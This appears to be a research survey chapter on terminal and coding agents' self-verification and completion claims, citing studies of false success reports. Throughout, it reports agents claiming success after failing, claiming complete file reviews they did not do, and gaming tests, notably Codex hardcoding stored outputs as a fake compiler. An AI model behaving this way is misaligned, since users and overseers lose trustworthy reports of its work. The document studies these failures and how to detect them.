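### Ten agents checking their own solutions

Besides writing tests, agents check their work by, for example, starting the program, opening the file it produced or querying a running service. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied all such checks in agents that work through a command line. They ran each of ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and several sizes of Qwen, three times on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1.

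A record of an agent's work shows what its checks found, but to tell whether a check was right, we also need to know whether the solution was correct at that moment, and the agent may have changed it since. Luo and colleagues therefore had three language models read each record and mark the command after which the agent first had a complete solution, meaning one it could in principle have submitted. The models also noted whether the agent then checked the solution and what the check showed. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the task environment and ran the benchmark's official grader on the result. About 98% of the replays gave a usable grade.

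| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| First complete solutions that the agent checks | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposes an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Exposed "errors" where the solution really is wrong | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Correct solutions that pass the agent's check | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Solutions passing the agent's check that are correct | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
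| Wrong solutions, with the error exposed, that are correct by the end | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

The agents almost always checked their work, although the standard instructions in this set-up do not tell them to. But nearly four in ten wrong solutions passed these checks with no visible problem, and a solution that passed was about as likely to be wrong as right.

The 51.5% covers only the first round of checks on the first complete solution. Agents often check and change more after that, so this figure is not the share of final completion claims that are true. The next section discusses how often agents tell users that failed work succeeded. If an agent only confirmed that an output file existed, that counted as a check without an error. An error counted as exposed if it was visible in the output, even when the agent overlooked it, so the agents themselves noticed at most 61% of their wrong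 solutions at this stage, and perhaps far fewer.

The labels are also somewhat noisy. On a small sample of 20 hand-checked records, the three judging models got all the labels right between 77% and 87% of the time. Luo and colleagues then combined the three models' judgments, which should reduce the errors.

### Why "error" deserves more trust than "no error"

The 92.7% and 51.5% figures describe the same checks. Much of the gap between them comes from the base rate, the share of solutions that were correct before any check. On average, only 31.9% of first solutions were correct.

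Take 100 first solutions, 32 of them correct and 68 wrong. The checks expose an error in about 42 of the wrong ones and raise a false alarm on about 3 of the correct ones. Of the 45 "errors", then, 42 are real, or 93%. The other 55 solutions pass, and they consist of 29 correct ones and 26 wrong ones that slipped through. That makes a pass right about 53% of the time. (Luo and colleagues average over the models' separate percentages, which gives the slightly lower 51.5%.)

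The same checks would give quite different results on easier work. The next table keeps the detection and false-alarm rates fixed and changes only the share of first solutions that are correct.

| First solutions that are correct | "Error" is right | "No error" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 93% | 53% |
| 50% | 86% | 70% |
| 80% | 61% | 90% |

Even when half the solutions are correct, so that the base rate favours neither answer, "error" is still the more reliable result. False alarms are rare because an error message is usually about something definite. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, an agent had to complete a mathematical proof for the proof checker Coq. Its first attempt would not compile, and the error message identified the line, which left little room for a false alarm. But when a check finds nothing, the solution may be correct, or the agent may have checked the wrong thing.

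At 80%, the order reverses. A team whose agent gets most of its routine tasks right can trust a pass more than Luo and colleagues' averages suggest. The added trust comes mostly from the agent's record on such tasks and less from the check.

The differences between models are consistent with this. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, got 12% of its first solutions right, and 30% of those that passed its own checks. GPT-5.5 got 49% and 64% right. A GPT-5.5 solution that passed was therefore more likely to be correct, but the pass itself was weaker evidence. It multiplied the odds that the solution was correct by about 1.8, compared with about 3 for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.5's checks also exposed an error in only 50% of its wrong solutions, compared with 70% for Qwen3.5-9B. Perhaps the small model makes cruder mistakes, which cause a crash or leave a file missing, while a strong model's remaining mistakes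 are the kind its own checks miss. If so, better models will not automatically make self-checking more informative, but ten models on 89 tasks are too few to confirm this explanation.

### Whether the checks make the work better

A check that is poor evidence for a reviewer can still help the agent. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, 31.9% of the agents' first complete solutions were correct, and 57.3% were correct by the end of the runs. All ten models improved, by between 14.6 and 36.5 percentage points. GPT-5.5 went from 49% to 79%.

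The gain reflects everything the agents did after their first complete solution, and some of their improvements may have had nothing to do with their checks. Nearly every agent checked its solution, so there was no group without checks to compare against. Still, it's hard to see how an agent would have fixed the Coq proof without compiling it. Luo and colleagues also found that models that repaired more of their exposed errors had higher final scores, with a correlation of 0.98. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because each repair adds a correct final solution, and part is probably because capable models are better at both solving tasks and repairing errors.

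In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled comparison for one kind of check, new test files. They began with 3,000 existing runs, six models on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The models differed widely in how often they wrote tests, but this seemed to make little difference to how many issues they solved. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one for 83.6% and solved 74.4%, and Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When agents wrote test files, they ran them about 6.5 times per issue on the issues they failed to solve, compared with 4.8 on those they solved, so a long record of testing may just mean that the agent was struggling.

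Comparisons between models are weak evidence of cause, so Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file per issue, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Issues where the agent started or stopped writing test files | Change in issues solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
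| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | −5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 68.0% | −13 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 74.6% | −9 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the tests are useless, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it does. Both models that stopped writing tests solved somewhat fewer issues, and for Kimi K2 Thinking the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Chen and colleagues tried each instruction only once per issue, and some of the original runs used a slightly different version of the agent software. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests or check a result with a quick command. The experiment suggests that writing an extra test file has a modest effect at best. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking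 read about half as much text per issue, which is a large saving for anyone charged by the amount of text.

GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues under each instruction, including 27 that it did not solve under the other. Some of this difference is surely due to chance.

The contents of the test files help explain the small effect. All five models that wrote enough tests to analyse used more commands that print a value than assertions, which compare a value with an expected one and fail if the two differ. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 5 assertions and 20 such print commands per solved issue. Printed values can help an agent understand the program. This is testing in the service of programming, in Marick's sense, and much of it can't fail when someone reruns it later. A reviewer who sees four new test files in a pull request may therefore assume that the work has passed 25 checks, although only 5 of them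 are assertions.

### Good tests and bad ones

An average over all tests can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Tan and colleagues gave an agent reproduction tests written by four separate tools and compared its success with and without them. To sort the tests, they had a language model write deliberately wrong repairs, such as ones that hide the symptom or handle only the reported input. For each test, they counted the wrong repairs that it accepted but the developers' own tests rejected. They classed the half of the valid tests that accepted the fewest as rigorous and the other half as lax.

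| Kind of test | Number | Bugs repaired without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

Rigorous tests raised success by 8.5 points, lax tests had no effect, and misaligned tests lowered it. Over all 1,578 tests the gain is roughly 2 points, which could easily go undetected in an experiment the size of Chen and colleagues'. The table also shows that the agent did much worse on the bugs with misaligned tests even before it received those tests, so misaligned tests seem to be concentrated on the hard bugs, where a good test was most needed.

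How often agents write bad tests depends greatly on the set-up. *REAgent* (2026), which presents an agent system for repairing reported bugs, counts a set of tests as correct only if it reproduces the bug, passes on the developers' repair and breaks nothing else. By that measure, a simple request to a model produced correct tests 13% of the time, and the system's more elaborate method did so 23% to 46% of the time. The paper argues that even imperfect tests can improve results substantially. Tan and colleagues' figures are consistent with this only if "imperfect" means something other than misaligned. Luo and colleagues, citing Chen and colleagues and *SWE-Mutation* (2026) by Sun and colleagues, say current models often struggle to write tests that distinguish a correct program from a realistic faulty one.

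A working team can't sort its tests this way. Tan and colleagues knew which tests were rigorous because they had the developers' repair and tests, and a team that already had those would not need the agent.

### Writing the test first

If a model writes worse tests after seeing its own code, the obvious fix is to have it write the tests first, as Willison recommends. Tan and colleagues built this idea into a method called CoHarden and measured each part.

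CoHarden requires the agent to write a reproduction test before editing any of the program's source files. The agent then writes a repair and revises the test to match. A language model produces up to twelve wrong variants of that repair, and CoHarden runs both the current test and its previous version on each one. If more than a fifth of all the variants pass the current test but fail the previous one, the agent receives the surviving variants as feedback and has to tighten the test, changing the repair where necessary. The process runs for at most five rounds. CoHarden uses no human-written repair, so a team could apply it to a new bug.

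The table gives the share of the 433 bugs that the agent repaired with and without each part.

| | Test written first | Test and repair written together |
|---|---|---|
| With tightening | 69.4% | 62.4% |
| Without tightening | 61.0% | 61.4% |

On its own, writing the test first made no difference to the repairs. It did produce better tests by the usual standard, as 82.6% failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' repair, compared with 72.7% when the agent wrote the test and the repair together. This agrees with Konstantinou and colleagues' result and shows that a more accurate test doesn't lead to a better repair if the test is still easy to satisfy. Tightening the test alone also did little, presumably because an agent that has misread the problem only makes its test stricter about the wrong thing. The 8-point gain came from writing the test first and also tightening it.

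Extra time doesn't fully explain the gain, since an agent that reviewed and revised its own work for the same number of rounds reached only 63.8%. CoHarden also beat plain joint writing with stronger models, scoring 76.2% against 70.0% with GPT-5.4 and 78.7% against 70.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. It costs more, at about $18 per bug with Opus 4.5 instead of $14.

An agent can improve its work only so much by examining itself, though. Nearly all the improvement came in the first few rounds. Tan and colleagues suspect that the test and the repair then start to adapt to each other again, so that the test checks more and more strictly for whatever the current repair already does. The wrong variants also come from a language model, so they will not include kinds of mistakes that the model fails to identify. In the Berlin example, CoHarden might well produce an export with the last invoice missing,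 but it would produce one in local time only if the model identified the time zone as a possible mistake.

### Teaching a model to check

Luo and colleagues asked whether agents can learn to check better. A smaller model, the student, worked on a task until it had a complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then took over the session as the teacher. It checked the solution, repaired it if necessary and checked again. They then trained the student to imitate only the teacher's part of the session.

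Training on about 7,500 such sessions per student raised the share of TerminalBench 2.1 tasks solved for all three students:

| Student model | Before training | Trained on the teacher's whole sessions | Trained on the teacher's checks of the student's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

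The middle column shows the usual method, in which the student copies a teacher that does the entire task. A student trained that way sees how to check a good model's solutions, but in use it must check its own, which fail in different ways. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not part of the training, the usual method lowered all three students' scores, with the largest drop, 26 points, for the smallest student. Training on checks changed the three scores by −2.2, +2.2 and +4.3 points.

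Better checking accounts for only part of the improvement. Averaged over the students, the net gain after the first solution rose by 7.2 points, but first solutions also improved by 5.5 points, even though the training covered only the later part of each session. Luo and colleagues have no firm explanation for the better first solutions.

The teacher also had instructions to take expected results from somewhere other than the program under test, such as a trusted tool or a fresh input whose answer follows from the task. Konstantinou and colleagues' results support a similar approach. Luo and colleagues kept a session for training only if the final solution passed the benchmark's official grader, so the students learned to check their own work from examples that had already passed an outside test.

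## Benchmarks that compare agents' completion claims with the actual result

Luo and colleagues graded each agent's first complete solution, which the agent could still fix before finishing. A user sees only the final message, and some benchmarks now compare that message with what the agent did or achieved. These benchmarks' results range from 3% to 100%, largely because the percentages have different denominators.

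The most common measure is the share of failed tasks on which an agent claims success. A user doesn't know which tasks failed, so she needs the share of success claims that are false. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks, and claims success on those 90 and on 8 of the 10 it failed. It claims success on 80% of its failures, but only 8 of its 98 claims, or about 8%, are false.

### What agents tell customers after a failure

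Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A language model plays the customer, the agent changes records through its tools, and a program compares the final state with the one the task requires. The models succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

Advani classified what the agents claimed after failing by searching their last messages for set phrases. "Successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or "shall I proceed" as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. By this method, 36% of the failures were false successes, 44% were honest and 21% were ambiguous. The phrase search matched human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs.

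The method gives the same label to an agent that reports a refund it never issued and an agent that issued the refund to the wrong card, because both claim success and both final states are wrong. But the first agent misreported its own actions, while the second may have misunderstood the customer in good faith, as the invoice agent did.

False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% (15 cases) in the telecom tasks. Advani hypothesizes that the telecom share is lower because the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, which makes a false claim easy to expose. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and the customer has to take its word. This remains a hypothesis because tau2-bench has only one setting where the customer can check, and that setting may differ from the others in other ways.

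Agents in the failed telecom runs mostly said that they had not solved the problem. Of these failures, 79% matched the search phrases for honest failure and only 18% were ambiguous. The gap therefore seems unlikely to come from the phrases fitting refunds and bookings better than technical support.

The rate of false success claims varied almost as much between models as between settings. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, two Anthropic models in 30% to 35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it replies. Advani found that when it falsely claimed success, it tended to argue in that reasoning that the action should have worked, without looking up whether it had.

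A customer who is told that a task is done is misled less often than these shares suggest. If every successful run also ended in a claim of success, about 7% of claims were false. Counting every ambiguous message as a false claim raises that to 11%. Without the ambiguous messages, the share is about 12% in the airline and retail tasks and 0.4% in telecom.

### How the choice of failures changes the rate

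On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping, Advani found that agents claimed success in 75.8% of failed runs overall, compared with 36% on tau2-bench. AppWorld agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs analyzed, 1,425 had recorded a success and 454 a failure.

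Those 1,879 runs are only part of AppWorld's published results, which cover four agent designs. Advani left out two designs that never wrote "fail", because their status carried no information. Advani also left out runs that stopped without recording a status. The two remaining designs produced 1,042 such runs, and counting them as failures lowers the 75.8% figure to about 49%.

However, a user of those agents would have fared much worse than the tau2-bench customers. The two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false. The agents used old models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which failed at most of the tasks, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. The same runs can yield 49%, 71% or 76%, depending on the denominator.

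When agents failed, they claimed success more often on AppWorld's easiest tasks (88% of failures) than on its hardest (70%). On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. The agents that made false claims seem to have stopped early and assumed that the job was done.

### Reviews that skipped files

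*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures only whether an agent did the work its report described. It therefore doesn't need to know the right answer to a task, as a benchmark that judges success would. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release decision, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next weeks of work. Each task has between 100 and 519 files to review.

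The tasks are long but feasible. Nothing is broken or missing, and each task's files fit in the context window of all eight proprietary models. The instructions ask the agent to say how it scoped its review. Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models twenty times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

A program used the record of each run to determine which files the agent had "touched". A file counted as touched if the agent received at least one line unique to it, either by opening the file or through a search. The agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the runs.

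An LLM judge then sorted the reports from those 774 incomplete runs into three groups:

- 409 were explicit overclaims (52.8%). In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 touched a single file of 240 and reported that it had read all 240 in full.
- 213 were omissions (27.5%), which did not mention the gap but did not claim a complete reading either. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, although it had never seen the contents of 85 of them.
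- 152 were admissions (19.6%). Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group it had not read.

Smyth and colleagues count both overclaims and omissions as "misleading" in their main figure of 80.4%. Unlike an overclaim, which is false whatever the reader assumes, an omission misleads only a reader who takes silence to mean that the agent read everything. Many readers would probably assume this, since the instructions asked for the scope of the review.

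The distinction also changes how the models compare. The table shows six of the twelve, with 100 runs each.

| Model | All files touched | Explicit overclaim | Omission | Admission | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
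| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |

Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest false statements, but it left the gap unmentioned in 54 runs. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed a complete reading. A buyer would prefer Grok-4.6 if they care only about explicit falsehoods, but Opus 5 if they want to learn about gaps.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had an easier task than most judges because it received the list of untouched files and only had to compare the report with it. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgment eight times, a single verdict matched the majority in 97.7% of cases. The verdicts are therefore stable, but they could still be consistently wrong. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, which does not affect the 80.4% figure.

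### What counts as reading a file

The benchmark counts a file as touched if the agent has read even one line, so an agent can touch a file of several hundred lines while knowing almost nothing about it. Agents read every line in only 19.3% of the runs, and in 17.8% of the runs where they touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. In one proof review, GPT-5.6-sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of the lines, and this counted as a complete review. By the ordinary meaning of "read", agents probably overclaimed more often than the benchmark records.

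In other respects the measure is strict. It groups an agent that misses one document out of 519 with one that opens only one proof out of 240. It also counts a file as untouched when a search finds nothing in it, though the search may have ruled out a particular fault there. The incomplete runs were not mostly near misses, which would have made 67.9% a harsh figure. False claims of a complete review were about as common among agents that had read less than a tenth of the text as among those that had read nearly all of it.

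Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and an agent that has to read only five files may well read them all. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Missed defects

Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four serious defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. This let them measure whether the skipped files mattered.

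| Kind of run | Planted defects that the report missed |
|---|---|
| All files touched | 32.4% |
| Omission | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 58.2% |
| Admission | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as those that touched every file. The likely reason is that agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the relevant lines, but only 1.8% of the others.

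The reviews that admitted gaps were the worst at finding defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, whose defects were hard to find. The four rows therefore do not compare reviews of equal difficulty. Admitting a gap does not close it, but the reader learns from the admission that someone still has to look at the remaining files.

In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues told six models either to delegate parts of the review to subagents or to do everything themselves. Delegation raised the share of planted defects found from 49.9% to 69.6% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each group. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

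With delegation, the number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183, so a reader who receives a report is less likely to be misled. When a review was incomplete, however, agents that delegated were less likely to admit it. Read alone, that difference in the last pair of figures suggests that delegation makes agents less honest, but the main agent may also not know what its subagents left unread. The experiment did not test this.

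The experiments don't show why agents overclaim. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents more for reports that look complete than for admitting gaps. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported and never had to learn the difference between doing the work and saying it was done. They note that OpenAI tried to reduce false claims in an earlier model by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

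### Judges that read the record

If the agent's own message is unreliable, a company could have another language model read the record of the run and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tried this on about 300 of the tau2-bench runs, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges.

Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Ties count as half. A judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has 1.

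The highest score from any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's last message. Even this judge would put more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order. Neither detailed checklists nor turn-by-turn instructions helped. Sonnet scored 0.63 when it also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

The judges apparently relied on tone. Advani also had them score honest failures, and they consistently rated these as more likely to have failed than false successes, even though the task failed in both. A judge can easily tell that the task failed when an agent says "I cannot process this refund", but an agent that falsely announces a refund sounds as if it has issued one.

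A much simpler program, trained on past runs to detect words and word pairs that accompany false success, did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. The AUROC dropped to 0.69 or lower when the program was trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, because it depends on each business's vocabulary. A company would have to label some of its own failures before using such a program.

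Advani adds that if staff review the most suspicious tenth of the runs, this program finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the reported figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the program sorted but about 45% of those the judge sorted. At the higher rate, even a perfect method would find only about 22% of the false successes in a tenth of the runs. The AUROC figures do not have this problem, and the simple program's is still clearly higher.

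All five judges are now more than a year old, and it is unclear whether newer ones would do better. Most of the prompts also allowed only a verdict and a confidence level, so the models without built-in reasoning had no room to work through the record.

### A fresh look at the final state

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots, suggests that the evidence a judge receives matters a great deal. Agents controlled robot arms through 30 tasks, such as setting up a chain of dominoes or finding a fake coin with a balance. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, and each tried every task with thirteen sets of robot commands. The study mainly tested which commands work best, but the agents also had to declare when they had finished, and a separate program checked the simulated objects to determine whether they had succeeded.

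Claude Code declared 96 of its 117 failed attempts complete (82.1%), and Codex declared 78 of its 110 (70.9%). Both agents succeeded far more often than they failed, so the share of all their completion claims that were false was lower, at 26.0% for Claude Code and 21.8% for Codex.

Bai and colleagues then had a fresh instance of GPT-6 Astra judge the agents' completion claims from the task instructions and the last camera images each agent received before making the claim. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and confirmed 95.4% and 98.7% of their true claims, respectively.

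For Codex, the judge was the same model as the worker, so catching these false claims did not require a better model or a better camera. Codex made 92.1% of its false claims without asking for another look at the scene, and Claude Code made 69.7% of its own that way. Each agent had the images from its last movement, but it had also planned that movement and presumably expected it to work, while the judge had only the task and the images.

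These results cover 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six whose outcome is hard to see in a still image, such as playing a tune, and one at which neither agent succeeded. On the omitted six, the judge rejected many true completions. A fresh look helps when the final state shows whether the work is right. With much software it doesn't; for example, the invoice export looks normal to anyone who doesn't know about Berlin time.

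Where the condition holds, accepting only the claims the judge confirmed could raise the share of accepted claims that are true. If the judge's rates applied to all of the agents' claims, that share would rise from 74% to about 90% for Claude Code and from 78% to about 95% for Codex.

Checking individual movements did much less. In a smaller experiment, the robot software reported to the agent whether each grasp or placement had worked, and in one version it also retried the failed ones. The share of failures that ended in a completion claim fell from 14 of 16 (87.5%) without these reports to 13 of 16 (81.2%) with reports alone and 15 of 20 (75.0%) with retries. Each version had only 60 attempts, and the number of false claims hardly changed. These checks can miss a failed task, because an agent can place every domino successfully and still leave a gap in the chain.

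The same study gives another example of a misleading share. Claude Code made fewer false success claims when it could write short programs for the robot than when it issued one command at a time (19 versus 27 in 90 attempts). Yet the share of its failures that it claimed as successes was higher (86.4% versus 71.1%), because its failures fell by a larger proportion than its false claims.

### Reports based on the agent's own check

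A robot agent could have checked its work by looking at the dominoes again, but in other tasks the agent has to invent its own check. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined such cases in *Finding the Right Fit* while comparing 66 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and handles its errors. For one combination, the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness, they read the records of all 45 tasks it failed out of 63 in Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line jobs.

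Thirty-five of the failed runs ended in a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. One would expect the same claim about a correct solution, so the claim was worthless as evidence. The combination solved 18 tasks, and if those runs also ended in such reports, about two thirds of the reports a user received were false.

The 100% comes from one model in one harness, with one run per task, so it should not be taken as a general rate. The harness may also have encouraged the wording, because it asks the agent to re-check all requirements before finishing. This request appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks and led to extra testing, but in the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues compared closely, they found no case where it decided the outcome.

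One of the failed tasks shows why. The agent had to design the circuits of a small game console whose picture would match a reference exactly. It did not have the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the model's picture with the circuits' picture. Genuine repairs reduced the mismatch more than a hundredfold. The agent then got the mismatch to zero by comparing frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the circuits, and took this as proof that the picture was perfect. When the harness prompted it to re-check, it spent seven more turns on the same comparison. The official grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

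After its work failed the test, the agent in effect changed the test, though it may honestly have thought that the frames belonged together. In a different harness, the same model also had to build its own test for the console, but this time it repaired the remaining defect and passed the official test.

In three of the 35 cases, the agent saw a sign of the failure and dismissed it, for example as a fault in its own test program. The official grader then failed the work on those points. Li and colleagues describe no such sign in the other 32 cases, which is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that agents' checks miss many wrong solutions.

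### Failing to notice and misreporting

The table lists the main rates. Its last column separates agents that may not have known about the failure from agents whose own records contradict their reports.

| Source and measure | Rate | Share of what | Main fault measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani: airline and retail agents claim success | 45–48% | 1,288 failed runs | Both, mixed |
| Advani: telecom agents claim success | 3% | 442 failed runs | Both, mixed |
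| Advani: AppWorld agents record "success" | 75.8% | 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status | Both, mixed |
| Smyth and colleagues: misleading report | 80.4% | 774 incomplete reviews | Misreporting |
| Smyth and colleagues: explicit overclaim | 52.8% | 774 incomplete reviews | Misreporting |
| Bai and colleagues: Claude Code declares completion | 82.1% | 117 failed attempts | Failure to notice |
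| Bai and colleagues: Codex declares completion | 70.9% | 110 failed attempts | Failure to notice |
| Li and colleagues: report says all requirements verified | 100% | 35 final reports on failed runs | Mostly failure to notice |

An agent can misreport in this sense without intending to deceive. After working through hundreds of files, it may lose track of which ones it opened. But its own record lists them, so a program could look them up before the agent sends its report. OverclaimBench's coverage count does nearly this, without assessing the quality of the review.

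Such a program would not have caught the console failure, because the agent had run the comparison it described. Catching that failure required a reference picture from outside the run. In the robot tasks, looking again at existing pictures was often enough.

Some researchers separate the two faults by ensuring that the agent meets an obstacle. Smyth and colleagues describe a study by Guo and colleagues, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2026), that made tasks impossible with broken tools, missing files or decoy sources. Agents concealed the problem and reported success. An agent is unlikely to do this out of ignorance when a tool has visibly failed, although a decoy source could fool an honest agent. Deliberately impossible tasks are also weak evidence of how often agents misreport ordinary work, which is why Smyth and colleagues kept theirs feasible.

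A few cases fall between the two faults. In one robot task, Codex reported that it had placed four upright dominoes in a chain, added that one had fallen "during handling", and declared the task complete. A person who read the whole message would learn about the fallen domino, but a system that recorded only whether the agent declared completion would count the task as done.

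## What hidden tests and expert reviewers find in work that passed

Rechecking the final images exposed most of the robot agents' false claims, but images aren't enough to judge a large program. For software, the usual outside checks are held-out tests and experienced reviewers. Researchers have applied both to work that had already passed a set of tests, and both rejected a good deal of it. The held-out tests also contained many mistakes.

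### Features that work alone and fail together

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs from written specifications. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for the core of an operating system.

Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests while it works, and each of these checks a single feature. The held-out tests combine features the way a user would. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test combines all three in one query. According to Zhao and colleagues, the held-out tests add no new requirements because the specification already requires the features to work together. The reference solution passes both sets.

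Zhao and colleagues measured the "reward hacking gap", which is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, in about 2,000 runs with three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode). In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding software chose which version of the program to develop further. An agent with a perfect visible score and a gap of 45 points fails 45% of the held-out tests.

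Bigger programs tend to have bigger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. (The paper's abstract gives 28 points and applies the figure to the gap in general.) But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so a team can't predict the gap for its own project from the number of lines.

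In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored result. Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines earlier in the same run, but the search software kept the version with the best score on the visible tests, which was the one using the table.

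| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's table of stored results | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Codex's earlier, genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| A database with separately written features | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

A promotion gate that looks only at the visible score would make the same choice as the search software.

### Whether the gap measures reward hacking

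Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. But an agent that honestly tries to make the features work together and fails also ends up with a positive gap. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time and failures are independent. Tests of one feature pass 95% of the time, and tests that combine four pass about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The gap is then 14 points without any gaming.

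One of the paper's experiments helps to separate the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged. If the agents could build the combinations but had no reason to, the gap should have closed. It mostly did on the database task, falling from 35 points to 9, but it widened by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help an agent that can build the combinations but lacks a signal to do so, and that some combinations are hard to build. That is a sensible reading of the result, but it doesn't fit well with the name they gave the gap.

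Other results also point to inability. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were almost the same. Zhao and colleagues inspected finished programs and found few deliberate exploits like the stored table. Far more often, the agent had written each feature separately, without the shared structure that would let one use another's results. In the database that scored 100% and 35%, the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had introduced. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking.

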